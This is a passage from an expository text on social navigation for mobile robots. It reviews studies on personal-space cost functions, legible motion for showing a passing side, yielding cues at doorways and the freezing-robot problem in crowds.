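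Hard boundaries cause problems, although the simplest way to use such findings is to forbid the robot to enter a circle around each person. The small robot in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* leaned forwards or back depending on which zone a person was in, and it rocked to and fro when someone stood exactly on a boundary. A forbidden circle can also block a corridor completely.

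Path-planning software often treats personal space as a penalty that rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to a person. It adds this penalty to the length of each possible path and picks the path with the lowest total. *Socially Acceptable Behaviour for Robots Approaching Humans using an Adaptable Personal Space* (Jeppesen, Bodenhagen and Krüger, 2017) uses a penalty that also depends on where the person's hands are, so that people can influence how the robot approaches them.

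Neggers and colleagues' results supply a formula for the cost. In their first experiment, 32 people walked down a corridor past a humanoid robot that came by at distances from 50 to 130 centimetres. Comfort C, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on the distance d in centimetres roughly as follows:

C = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − exp(−d² / (2 × 39²)))

In the formula, 5.71 sets how high comfort can rise and 39 sets how quickly it rises. The 39 is a midpoint because people were more comfortable at a given distance when the robot had been moving further away from trial to trial than when it had been coming closer. The formula's maximum comfort is 6.71, so the comfort lost at any distance is 6.71 − C.

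Suppose a robot's straight path would take it past a person at 50 centimetres. It can start to veer away 3 metres before it reaches them and return to its line 3 metres after. The designer decides that one point of comfort is worth 10 centimetres of extra travel.

| Distance when alongside | Extra travel | Comfort lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0 cm | 2.51 points | 25.1 cm |
| 80 cm | 3.0 cm | 0.70 points | 10.0 cm |
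| 110 cm | 11.9 cm | 0.11 points | 13.0 cm |
| 140 cm | 26.4 cm | 0.01 points | 26.5 cm |

The robot should pass people at a distance of 80 centimetres. This detour adds 3 centimetres of travel and almost two points of comfort, so it is worthwhile even if the designer would accept only 2 centimetres of extra travel per point. Another 30 centimetres of clearance adds three times as much travel and little comfort. The widest path comes out slightly worse than no detour, although it is just beyond the distances Neggers and colleagues tested.

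If a parked bed blocks the 80-centimetre path and the only alternative is another corridor 20 metres longer, the robot would take the detour only if the designer valued a point of comfort at about 8 metres of extra travel. The robot would do better to wait until the person has gone.

To reflect the Eindhoven findings, the penalty for being close to a person should extend further behind them than in front. A planner can also penalize speed near people, so that the robot slows down when it has no room to move over.

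Like Soni and Fox's vehicle, such a planner trades the person's comfort for its own progress at a rate that somebody has set, and it has no rule giving people priority. An operator in a hurry could cut the value of a comfort point from 10 centimetres to 1, and the robot would again pass at 50 centimetres. Where people are entitled to go first, the planner needs that rule as a separate constraint, along with a physical safety limit that it cannot break to save time.

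### How far the numbers carry

Most of these figures come from young people at universities. Participants averaged 25 years old in Gao and colleagues' study and 26 in Jafari and colleagues' study, where 20 of the 32 volunteers were already familiar with mobile robots. Young people like these can step aside easily, but someone with a walking frame may want more room and time. Gao and colleagues' sample was also largely East Asian, so it would be unwise to apply their boundaries unchanged in a Seattle hospital.

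The distance people prefer to keep from a robot also shrinks with experience, as Leichtmann and colleagues found. Staff on a hospital ward may accept a closer robot after a month, but new visitors encounter it every day.

The definition of distance also varies. The 80 centimetres in the example run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person, which leaves a gap of only about 36 centimetres. A wider robot at the same centre-to-centre distance would almost touch the person.

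Evidence on whether a robot's height affects people's comfort at close range is mixed. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) seated 19 people in front of a humanoid 1.87 metres tall for three-minute conversations at 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres. Average comfort fell only from 8.32 to 7.64 out of 10, though individual ratings ranged from 2 to 10. Everyone started at 2 metres and moved closer while the robot stayed in place, so they had talked with it for nine minutes before sitting half a metre away. People may respond very differently when an unfamiliar tall robot walks up to them.

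It is less certain that people mind when a robot keeps too far away. In Neggers and colleagues' corridor study, distance beyond about 90 centimetres did not reliably increase comfort. In Jafari and colleagues' study, ratings peaked when the robot passed 0.75 to 1 metre to the side and dipped at wider gaps, but the relationship was not statistically significant and few trials had gaps that wide. A huge detour may look odd, but the stronger objection is that it takes the robot longer and can put it in somebody else's way.

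### Courtesy or avoidance

A robot that passes a nurse at a distance of 80 centimetres may pass a laundry bin in the same way. She can reasonably conclude that it avoids collisions, but she has no sign that it is deferring to her. The comfort experiments don't settle how people interpret such a gap, because Gao, Jafari, Neggers and their colleagues asked about comfort and related feelings, not about whether the robot had let anyone go first.

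The final distance between a robot and a person also doesn't show which of them made room. Neggers and colleagues programmed their robot to drive straight on, and when it started only 60 centimetres to one side, participants increased the gap by about 12 centimetres on average. Anyone judging the robot by closest distances alone would credit it with room that the participants had made. To judge whether a robot is deferential, an observer has to record who changed course and when.

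Neggers and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot leaving its straight path is a cue that it has noticed someone, and they suspect that people get annoyed when a robot never does this. If they are right, a robot that keeps its distance will seem most courteous when it moves over early, before the person has had to adjust, and stays out of the space the person is heading for. A robot that swerves at the last moment may end up just as far away, but by then the person has already stopped or stepped aside.

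Sometimes a person wants the robot to come near, as when a nurse needs the sample it is carrying. In *Come Closer* (2023), people came within an average of 0.99 metres of a robot receptionist with an introverted manner and 1.36 metres of an extroverted one, but the robot's manner made no difference to those who had no business with it. A planner that uses only people's positions cannot distinguish those who need the robot from those who don't. It also needs evidence of what the person wants, such as a hand held out for the sample, to determine whether the robot should approach or stay clear.

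## Motion that shows on which side a robot will pass

Requiring a planner to keep a robot 80 centimetres away from people does not determine whether the robot passes them on the left or the right. Someone walking towards the robot needs to know which early. If the robot stays on the centre line until the last metre, the person has to guess, and a wrong guess puts both of them on the same side. If both then correct at once, they can end up in a deadlock, where each waits for the other or both keep moving to the same side.

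A robot can avoid this by moving over earlier and somewhat further than it has to. This is legible motion applied to a corridor. The theory of legible motion grew out of work on robot arms.

### How an observer reads a path

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) assume that people expect a robot to act efficiently. If you watch a robot arm reach across a table with two bottles on it, you judge how wasteful its movement so far would be for reaching each bottle. The bottle for which the movement seems least wasteful is the most likely target.

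In a corridor, the two passing sides take the place of the bottles. Goyal and colleagues write the observer's belief that the robot has intention g as

P(g) ∝ exp(−C(g) / λ)

C(g) is the cost of the path so far if the robot's intention is g. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every possible intention and then scales the results to add up to 100%. λ (lambda) is larger when the observer is less attentive. When λ is close to zero, the observer is certain that the robot has the intention with the lowest C(g). When λ is very large, all intentions seem equally likely.

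Suppose the path so far has a cost of 1.0 if the robot means to pass on the left and 1.6 if it means to pass on the right. For an attentive observer with λ = 0.3, exp(−cost/λ) is 0.0357 for left and 0.0048 for right, so the observer assigns left a probability of 88%. For a distracted observer who sees the same movement with λ = 2, the values are 0.607 and 0.449, and the probability of left is only 57%. For a given λ, only the difference between the two costs matters, and it would have to grow from 0.6 to 4.0 for the distracted observer to be as sure as the attentive one.

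Travelling a long way left is not wasteful if the robot's goal is on the left, so the cost should count only the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate this by adding the cost of the path so far to the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, then subtracting the lowest cost of reaching it from the start.

### Legible and predictable motion

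People often assume that a robot that moves as expected will also be easy to read. Dragan and colleagues showed that these two properties can conflict, and Bayes' rule shows why:

P(g | path) ∝ P(path | g) × P(g)

Predictable motion maximizes P(path | g), where g is the side on which the robot will pass. Someone who already knows that the robot will pass on the left sees it move as they expected. Legible motion maximizes P(g | path), so that someone who doesn't yet know the side can infer it from the path. This probability also depends on P(g), how likely the observer thought that side was before the robot moved.

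For example, a robot has to drive through one of two points 4 metres ahead, one half a metre left of the centre line and the other half a metre right. It is heading for the left point. The cost is the detour in metres, and λ is 0.1. The table compares three ways of covering the first metre.

| Position after one metre forwards | Observer's belief in "left" | Extra travel in total |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the centre line | 50% | 1 cm |
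| On the direct line to the left-hand point | 60% | 0 cm |
| Already half a metre to the left | 84% | 9 cm |

The direct line is the most predictable path, but after a metre an observer's guess about which side the robot will take is still not much better than chance. By travelling 9 centimetres farther, the robot can make its side fairly clear. The exaggerated motion results from a computer's search for the path with the highest P(g | path), so nobody has to program the exaggeration explicitly.

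An efficient path is both legible and predictable when it makes sense for only one goal, such as when a robot at one end of a straight corridor drives towards the far end.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. Scores combined speed with correctness and averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The effect was real but small, with the type of movement accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

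One difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as efficient for a robot. When the team asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. People would probably disagree less about a robot on wheels, because it resembles the dot, which people expected to travel in a straight line.

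Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In another experiment, with 297 people, Dragan and Srinivasa let the dot's path become more and more inefficient, raising the limit from 10 units to 320. People recognised the target sooner as the limit rose to 40, but raising it further didn't help. In a follow-up, viewers of the 320-unit path were less confident about the target than viewers of the 40-unit path, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither target. A corridor robot that swings all the way over to the wall could have the same problem, since it may look as if it is heading for a side door or has lost its way.

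### Adding the observer's belief to the planner

The planner described earlier added a penalty for discomfort to the length of each path. A legible planner also includes a reward for helping the observer infer the robot's intention correctly.

Goyal and colleagues' planner plans three seconds ahead in ten steps. Twenty times a second, it samples 250 possible movements, predicts where the person will be if they keep their speed and direction, and calculates a penalty for each movement. For every step, it multiplies the observer's belief by a weight and subtracts the result from the penalty. The weight is 0.67 at the first step and falls evenly to 0.07 at the last.

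The weights can decide between two movements that are equally safe and equally long. One makes the observer 90% sure of the robot's side during the first five steps and 60% sure during the last five. The other makes the observer 60% sure during the first five and 90% sure during the last five. Their average clarity is the same, but the first five weights add up to 2.67 and the last five to 1. The first movement therefore scores 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 and the second 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5, so the planner chooses the first and the robot moves over early.

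### Five controllers in one hallway

This leaves open which intention the robot should make clear. Much of the earlier work on legible navigation chose the destination. But someone about to meet a robot head-on cares more about where it will go in the next two metres than about where it will end up. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, extended the theory from fixed goals to passing sides, and Goyal and colleagues directly compared the two.

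The hallway was 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, with room dividers for walls. In the first study, 45 people from a university played factory inspectors who had to place coloured stickers on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot drove in the opposite direction, so the person and the robot met head-on at every crossing. Each person made six crossings with each of the robot's five controllers.

The team counted a conflict as settled from the moment the robot's and the person's current courses would take them past each other with at least 0.8 metres between their centres, as long as this remained true. The table gives the time from that moment until they were closest, the robot's share of the avoiding, and people's ratings on nine-point scales.

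| Controller | What it makes clear | Settled before closest point | Robot's share | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | The passing side that is already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive passing side | The side the walker seems less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed passing side | A side picked at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
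| No signalling | Nothing, it only avoids collisions | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | The end of the hallway it is driving to | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. The difference between 0.08 and 0.28 seconds is too small to matter, and in both cases the robot and the walker were almost level with each other before their courses left a comfortable gap. People also changed speed more abruptly beside these two controllers than beside the three that signalled a side.

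The theory explains this quite well. In a straight hallway, the efficient path to the far end also shows most clearly that the robot is going there, so the destination controller had nothing to exaggerate. Its reward for heading straight there probably also kept it in the middle, which would explain why it did even less of the avoiding than the robot that signalled nothing. One participant complained that it "took the same path I was moving".

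*Social Momentum* (2018), by Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, presents the most successful controller, a planner for places with several walkers. The planner estimates from people's recent movement how each person intends to avoid the others, then picks an action that reinforces what they already expect.

With one robot and one walker, the planner treats them as two bodies turning around each other and calculates their angular momentum. Its sign gives the side on which they will pass. Its size is proportional to their closing speed multiplied by the gap at which they would pass if neither changed course, so it is zero when they are heading straight at each other. If the walker drifts a little towards one wall, the planner rewards moving the robot towards the other. This widens the gap and makes the passing side more obvious, so the walker can commit to it.

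Social Momentum had an advantage in settling time, because that measure depends on the same projected gap that the planner is designed to widen. The walkers' smoother movement is more independent evidence in its favour. Mavrogiannis helped design the planner and co-wrote the comparison, and the team tuned each controller separately, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the result.

### Letting the walker choose the side

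The fixed controller settled conflicts about as early as the adaptive one, and people walked just as smoothly beside it. Yet they rated it no more competent than the robot that signalled nothing, and clearly less competent than the two that adapted. They also thought it was more likely to bump into them.

A coin toss before the encounter decided which side the non-adaptive robot would take. About half the time, it signalled early and clearly that it was about to take the side the walker was already heading for, and the walker understood and had to move. One participant said that the robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". The adaptive controller predicted which side the walker would take and signalled the other one, and people said it gave them space.

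A robot that passes on a fixed side can announce its plan early and politely, but the person still has to adapt to it. An adaptive robot defers by letting the person's movement determine the side and then clearly signalling that it will comply. People seem to rate adaptive robots higher, although this may also be because these robots are less often in the way.

Local custom did not remove the need for a robot to show which side it would take in Goyal and colleagues' hallway. Although 69% of encounters there ended on the same side, following this custom did not produce better encounters. The destination controller ended up on the customary side 81% of the time and the silent controller 76%, because the walkers chose the side for them, yet these two controllers did worst. The fixed controller ended up there 51% of the time, close to what its coin tosses alone would produce. Walkers mostly gave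 up the custom when the robot clearly took the other side.

Custom can still affect how people read a movement. In Bayes' rule it belongs in P(g), the belief that the observer starts with. Goyal and colleagues' formula leaves this out and treats both sides as equally likely beforehand. Suppose instead that people expect the customary side with a probability of 69%, and that the robot makes the movement from the first example, with costs of 1.0 and 1.6. Their belief in the side it is signalling becomes:

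| Side the robot signals | Attentive observer (λ = 0.3) | Distracted observer (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The customary side | 94% | 75% |
| The other side | 77% | 38% |

An attentive person can tell which side the robot will take, whether or not it is the customary one. A distracted person would still expect the customary side, even while the robot was moving to the other. If the model is right, a robot should keep to the customary side when people are looking at their phones and nothing in their movement suggests they will do otherwise. Nobody has tested this prediction, because the distraction study left out the fixed controller.

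### What people could not report

After each trial, Goyal and colleagues also asked participants to rate whether they could tell quickly and accurately "where the robot wants to go". The ratings did not differ reliably between the five controllers, even though people had committed to a side more than a second earlier with some than with others.

The wording probably explains much of this. The item is about the robot's goal and comes from research on reaching arms, where the goal is what an observer needs to find out. In this trial the robot shuttled between the two ends of a hallway the whole time, so its goal was the one intention that everybody already knew.

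The team analysed settling times after this item had shown nothing, and it describes that analysis as exploratory. Trying a new measure after the planned one fails gives researchers more chances to find a pattern by luck. But the gap here, between 1.63 and 0.28 seconds, is large, and the ranking held when the team changed the threshold from 0.8 metres to other values between 0.6 and 1.0 metres.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Implicit Behavioral Cues for Enhancing Trust and Comfort in Robot Social Navigation*, had a similar problem with clarity ratings. Lian, Kim and Ha had 15 people walk down a hallway towards a small robot steered by a hidden operator. The robot either drove normally, stopped suddenly, slowed down, curved to one side or spoke a phrase such as "Passing on your left". The curved path had the highest average on all five ratings. It scored clearly higher than normal driving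 and the sudden stop on comfort, trust and the room it left, but the differences in clarity between the five behaviors were too small to be reliable.

Some people hesitated after the spoken message, perhaps because they had to work out whose left the robot meant, and sometimes the announced side was not the one they preferred. They also tended to keep watching the robot to see whether it would do what it had said. One participant could not tell from the announcement whether the robot would leave any space. A curved path shows this sooner than a person can work out what the announcement means.

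### Distracted walkers

For their second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people and distracted them during the sticker task by having them listen to a passage through earbuds and answer questions about it on a phone. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive controller or no signalling, and the team compared the results with those from the first study.

The distraction raised people's ratings of mental demand from 4.1 to 8.6 out of 21 and slowed their walking from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second. Signalling a side still helped them. Conflicts were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive controller and 0.81 seconds with no signalling. People also changed speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the robot that did not signal.

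These effects no longer appeared in the ratings, as distracted participants rated all three controllers about the same for competence and discomfort. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what it means. Someone answering questions on a phone may drift left because the robot is drifting right, and remember only that nothing went wrong. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys from busy staff could therefore wrongly conclude that legible motion has no benefit.

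The team expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones but found no evidence of that. Social Momentum's lead over the silent robot was 1.35 seconds in the first study and 1.54 in the second. Distracted walkers seemed to benefit more when they walked faster, but the overall test for an effect of speed was not significant.

The second study had different participants, and slower walking lengthens every interval, so its longer times don't show that distraction makes encounters easier. The robot also accelerated more sharply around distracted people, and even without signalling it did 20% of the avoiding, compared with 14% in the first study.

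The study also does not show what value of λ describes a person with a phone. The team varied how distracted people were, but the robot did not estimate their attention or adjust its movements to it. That would be the obvious next step, but it would probably help only up to a point. With λ = 2, the robot would need more than six times the difference in cost to make its side equally clear, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that people lose confidence in very exaggerated paths. At some point it makes more sense to leave the distracted person so much room that they don't need to interpret the robot's path.

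### What warehouse workers asked for

Students who meet a robot for a few minutes may want different things from people who work beside one all day. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* combines five small studies from Amazon warehouses, where robots move carts through the same aisles as workers. They held focus groups with 24 workers, and one researcher trained for a shift as a cart worker. In the other three studies, workers and managers walked around robots or acted out encounters with them. The robots included Proteus, a flat robot that drives under a cart and lifts it.

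Workers most wanted the robots to move consistently, which meant driving in straight lines, keeping a constant distance from the walls and avoiding jerks and sudden reversing. They suggested that robots show direction with indicators like those on a car. Nobody proposed that a robot should move over early or exaggerate its path. When participants acted as a robot meeting someone head-on, they flashed imaginary indicators or waved towards the side they were going to take.

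This may not count against legible motion, because people are often unaware of the movements they rely on, as the distracted walkers showed. Still, Knepper helped design Social Momentum and had no obvious reason to play legible motion down. The shift on the warehouse floor is another example of people relying on cues they may not notice. Training there requires workers to use their voices and hand signals at intersections, but they rarely did. They could tell from context where others were going, because empty pallet jacks go towards the centre of the building and full ones towards the loading doors.

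Workers suggested a simpler way to achieve the same end. They wanted the robots to drive off-centre in the aisles, so that anyone coming the other way could see at once which side was free. The robot's legible path is then also its normal one, so it needs no exaggerated motion, and people who work there every day will learn what to expect. But someone who needs the robot's side, perhaps to reach a shelf, has to cross in front of it or wait for it to move.

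A robot in the warehouse also could not rely on a fixed convention, because one that always kept right would choose the wrong side whenever a pallet stood there. Workers showed very little preference for passing on the right. They steered their loads wherever the poles and pallets left room, and used context and each other's gaze to agree on a side. They agreed at a distance of about 3 metres in cluttered aisles and up to 15 metres in open ones. Someone following another cart had to pass on the same side as the leader, or the two would block the aisle.

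The workers wanted to know where each robot was going, and one proposed a sign on the back with the number of its drop-off point. Their aisles branch, so a robot's destination determines whether it will turn off before it reaches them or whether they will have to pass it. Goyal and colleagues' hallway had nowhere to turn off, so the workers' request does not contradict that study's findings about destinations. In a building with junctions, a person may need to know first where a robot is going and then on which side it will pass.

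Consistency is harder to reconcile with adaptation. Most workers assumed the robots were too simple to take account of people, and were content to work around them as long as the robots behaved the same way every time. They made requests only when the researchers asked them to imagine smarter robots. They then wanted the right of way, about 2 metres of distance, and robots that made room before a tight spot. The focus groups also wanted priority for whoever had the heaviest load, the worst view or the least mobility. A robot can perhaps be both consistent and adaptive by following one rule that people can learn, such as always moving away from the side the person is on. Its path would vary between encounters, but workers could still predict it. Fraune and Knepper stress that nobody has yet tested the workers' suggestions on the floor.

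### Slow robots and single walkers

The hallway robot never drove faster than 0.33 metres per second, about a third of the walkers' speed. At that pace, the robot and a walker are still about 2.3 metres apart 1.63 seconds before their closest point. If the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, like the slower one in Jafari and colleagues' hallway, the same warning time would require a gap of about 4 metres. It would have to start moving over sooner, when its guess about the walker was less certain. A slow robot also gives people little to fear, which may have let the distracted participants concentrate on their phones.

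Each participant in the two studies met a single robot in an otherwise empty corridor. In a busier one, passing on the side that suits one person can block another who is walking two steps behind or coming from the opposite direction. Social Momentum's designers considered this problem, and in their simulations the method produced less tangled paths than common collision-avoidance methods. But simulated walkers follow rules, and Goyal and colleagues are only now moving their system into a crowded university building.

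The most basic problem is that moving aside both signals the robot's side and clears the person's path. People who walk more smoothly beside Social Momentum may have understood it earlier, or they may have had more room. The fixed controller's side was random, so the benefit does not come only from following the local custom, but that controller also vacated half the hallway. Hart and colleagues separated the two effects by having their robot signal with a head on a screen and turn too late for its movement to help. Nobody has done the equivalent for motion alone, and it may not be possible, because any movement large enough for people to interpret also changes how much room they have.

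This matters less to a designer than to a theorist, since people benefit either way, but it does mean the results apply only where there is room to move over. Some of the warehouse walkways were 1.2 metres wide and the carts took up nearly all of that, so workers looked ahead for a quieter route and sometimes turned round to avoid passing.

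## Giving way at doorways and in narrow passages

In a corridor with room for two, a robot mostly just needs to move over early. At a doorway, or between a parked bed and a wall, only one can pass at a time, so the robot and the person both need to know which of them will wait.

### From conflict to clear doorway

The robot first has to detect the conflict. Suppose the nurse is 4 metres from the door and walking at 1.3 metres per second, and the robot is 2.5 metres away and moving at 0.7. She will reach the door in 3.1 seconds and the robot in 3.6, so neither can get through before the other arrives.

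Next, the robot has to decide who goes first. A hospital rule may settle this. Without one, the software can try to predict what the person will do, but people vary. *AToM* (2025) describes a live test in which ten people each walked through a doorway 20 times while a robot was also trying to use it. Of the two people it gives as examples, one always went first after round 5, while the other went first for a while, then let the robot go first after round 15. The robot moved more efficiently once a person's habit was stable, and nobody collided with it. However, if a robot learns that one nurse tends to hang back and so always goes ahead of her, she has to wait every time because she was polite.

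The robot then has to show its decision early, but not too early. In *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a delivery robot in a straight corridor while a hidden operator controlled it. They felt less safe when it avoided them abruptly at 2 or 4 metres. They liked it to move sideways, but 6 metres was uncomfortably close for this and some found 10 metres confusing, so the team chose 8 metres. At a combined approach speed of 2 metres per second, that gives the person four seconds' notice. A robot that stops 10 metres short of a doorway would probably also confuse people, because the stop would seem unrelated to them.

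Once the robot has decided whether to go first or yield, it has to hold that decision. Switching from going to yielding delays the robot by a few seconds, but switching from yielding to going makes its yield signal false, perhaps when a nurse is already in the doorway. The software should therefore make the first change easy and the second very hard, even if the planner suddenly finds a gap.

The robot should start moving again when the person is through, not when a timer runs out. Someone with a walking frame who moves at half a metre per second covers only 2.5 metres in five seconds.

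### Five cues at one door

Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, compared ways of showing the decision. They showed 102 people silent videos from the viewpoint of someone walking towards a robot, with a doorway to one side that both wanted to enter. The robot drove up at 0.7 metres per second and did one of five things:

- stopped abruptly at the edge of the doorway
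- slowed down over the last metre and stopped there
- stopped, then backed up 10 centimetres
- stopped, then turned 40 degrees away from the door
- stopped, then turned 55 degrees towards the door and back, twice, a bit like a person waving someone through

When the robot backed up, 85% of viewers said they should go first, compared with 75% after the plain stop and 75% after the nudges towards the door. Backing up also had the highest average ratings for trust, understanding, comfort, liking and how well it would fit in among pedestrians, but its lead over the nudges could be due to chance. It beat the plain stop by 0.8 points out of 7 for understanding and only 0.35 for trust.

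A quarter of viewers misread the nudges, which the team had expected to do best because they were the most human-like. A turn towards the door can easily look like the start of driving through it. Viewers were still more confident about the nudges than about any other cue except backing up.

All five videos showed a robot yielding, so a viewer who answered "me first" every time would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show how often people would mistake a robot that is about to go for one that is waiting, which is the more dangerous error. The gap between 85% and 75% is also about ten people, and the team did not test it statistically.

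A robot that simply stops at a doorway probably won't make it clear that it is giving way. A stuck or broken robot looks the same, and the stopped robot is still at the edge of the doorway, ready to drive through. Backing away should be clearer, because a robot that had broken down or was about to go first would be unlikely to do it.

Slowing down scored about the same as stopping. This surprised Hetherington and colleagues, who cite research in which smooth, early braking by a car helped pedestrians decide sooner. They suspect that a longer period at low speed would have revealed a difference.

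### Backing up or moving aside

In *How to Make Nonhumanoid Mobile Robots More Likable*, Kaiser, Glatte and Lauckner (2019) had 29 Bosch employees each meet a boxy hospital robot at a bottleneck in a hallway. The person and the robot reached the bottleneck at the same time, either side by side or from opposite ends. Two raters watched the recordings for signs of hesitation, such as slowing down or checking the robot twice.

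| What the robot did | Trials | Person did not hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Drove on | 58 | 25 (43%) |
| Stopped for 5 seconds | 56 | 28 (50%) |
| Moved aside and paused for 3 seconds | 58 | 46 (79%) |

Participants liked the robot that stopped without moving aside as much as the one that moved aside, and far more than the one that drove on. They thought the stopping robot was polite, but they hesitated almost as often with it as with the one that drove on. The participants worked for the robot's manufacturer and knew that it would not hit them, so people unfamiliar with the robot might well hesitate more.

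Hetherington and colleagues conclude that a robot should back up where this clears the person's path and move aside where it doesn't. In their videos, the door was to one side, so reversing cleared it. When a robot and a person meet head-on at a gap, a robot that reverses in a straight line stays in the person's way. Hetherington and colleagues also point out that nobody had tested how people behind a robot react when it reverses. Mark Chaney says the robot he met in West Hollywood backed into him.

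The best live evidence for reversing comes from *Back-off* (Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler, 2021). The researchers first showed videos to 167 people. *You Are In My Way* (Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues) reports that almost twice as many viewers understood the robot to be yielding when it backed up as when it stopped and waited. Another 78 people then met the robot in person. It stopped and waited, backed up 19 centimetres in one second, or backed up 54 centimetres in three. In the second encounter, people got past more efficiently when the robot backed up the short distance than when it only stopped. By the third, every strategy delayed them very little. The short back-off may therefore help most when someone has met the robot once but isn't yet used to it. The live results give less support than the videos for using it with people who meet the robot only once, such as hospital visitors.

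How far should a robot reverse? Reinhardt and Bengler (2021), in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, had 50 people in virtual reality choose the shortest back-off that would still be clear. For a robot L metres long, seen from the side, their choices averaged roughly

back-off in metres = 0.51 + 0.20 × L

A robot half a metre long would need to reverse 61 centimetres, and one a metre long only 71. Both distances are far more than the 10 centimetres that worked in the doorway videos. The participants had just seen a demonstration in which the robot reversed 1.2 metres, which may have led them to ask for a longer distance.

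The back-offs they designed lasted one second on average, the same as the short version in the live test. Reinhardt and Bengler suspect that duration matters more than distance. One second seems a sensible starting point, but a robot that covers 61 centimetres in that time has to reverse briefly at more than 1 metre per second. In a busy corridor, a shorter and slower movement would be safer for anyone behind the robot.

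The same conflict arises when a robot arm and a person reach for one object. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) extracted the features of human hesitations in such conflicts and built software that reproduces them in a robot's movement. In their experiment, this worked better than simply stopping. They call these hesitations "negotiative". Unlike a robot that backs off at a door, an arm that hesitates can still continue if the person withdraws, which suits a conflict where nobody has priority yet. If the person is entitled to go first, the arm should pull back far enough to make that clear.

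### Turning sideways in an aisle

Two people can often squeeze past each other in spaces too narrow for them to walk side by side. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) had pairs of colleagues play a shop clerk and a customer and recorded 54 crossings in narrow aisles. In 99 of the 108 individual movements, the person stepped aside, kept sliding forwards and turned their body just before the other passed. The clerk usually turned well before the customer, so the order of turning reflected who was deferring to whom.

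Researchers programmed a robot 54 centimetres wide to give way to people in a 95-centimetre aisle. It stepped towards the wall when a person came within 4 metres and started to turn 60 degrees when the two were 1.8 seconds from passing. The turn takes just over a second at the robot's top turning speed, so the robot could finish about 0.7 seconds before they drew level.

Each of 23 people met the robot with and without the turn, and with the robot either sliding forwards or waiting. They rated the robot as warmer and liked it more when it turned. They also rated it as warmer when it slid forwards, but they didn't like it more, and some thought it was in a hurry.

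The robot was nearly round, so turning freed hardly any space. People must have been responding to what the turn seemed to mean. This is hard to show when a robot moves over in a hallway, because moving over also makes room. However, Senft and colleagues measured only impressions, so they did not test whether people walked past more smoothly. The turn also pointed the robot's face at the customer, and some customers felt watched.

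The robot's courteous movements did not settle every encounter. It picked a side and kept to it, so when some participants chose the same side and tried to make it change, the robot stopped in front of them until they moved. This gave the robot priority for a few seconds, although its designers had meant it to defer.

### The freezing robot

That standstill was a deadlock between two parties. A robot can also get stuck on its own when people would happily have made room. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner judges every way forward to be unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. (Soni and Fox use the name for a vehicle that pedestrians have learned to hold up, which is a different cause of the same standstill.)

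Suppose a person 60 centimetres wide is walking down a corridor 3 metres wide. The planner can't predict exactly where they will walk, so it adds 30 centimetres on either side of them for each second it looks ahead. One second ahead, they might be anywhere in a strip 1.2 metres wide. Four seconds ahead, the strip is 3 metres wide, so the planner treats the whole corridor as blocked by one pedestrian.

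Trautman and Krause argue that better prediction doesn't address the cause. A planner might know exactly how four people would walk down the corridor if the robot weren't there, but if they would walk abreast and fill it, the planner would still find no gap. In reality they would move over when they saw the robot, and a planner that treats people as moving obstacles leaves this out. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) says the planner needs a model of "joint collision avoidance".

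Trautman and Krause's model scores whole sets of paths, one for each person and one for the robot:

plausibility of the set = plausibility of each path on its own, multiplied together × a closeness factor

The closeness factor falls towards zero if any two bodies would come too near each other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person and a robot each have a plausibility of 0.8 for going straight on and 0.3 for shifting a little. If both go straight, they nearly collide, so the factor is 0.01 and the set scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0064. If both shift, the factor is 0.9 and the set scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081. Both shifting is more than twelve times as plausible, so the planner predicts that outcome and the robot shifts.

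Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested cooperative navigation in a university cafeteria at lunchtime and report 488 runs in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. At densities near one person per square metre, a cooperative planner that also modelled where diners tend to go did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that planner, and more than twice as often as a simpler cooperative planner that didn't model where diners go. The second comparison is the fairer measure of what cooperation adds, because the first also includes the effect of modelling where diners go. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the crowd. The diners barely noticed the robot until the team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

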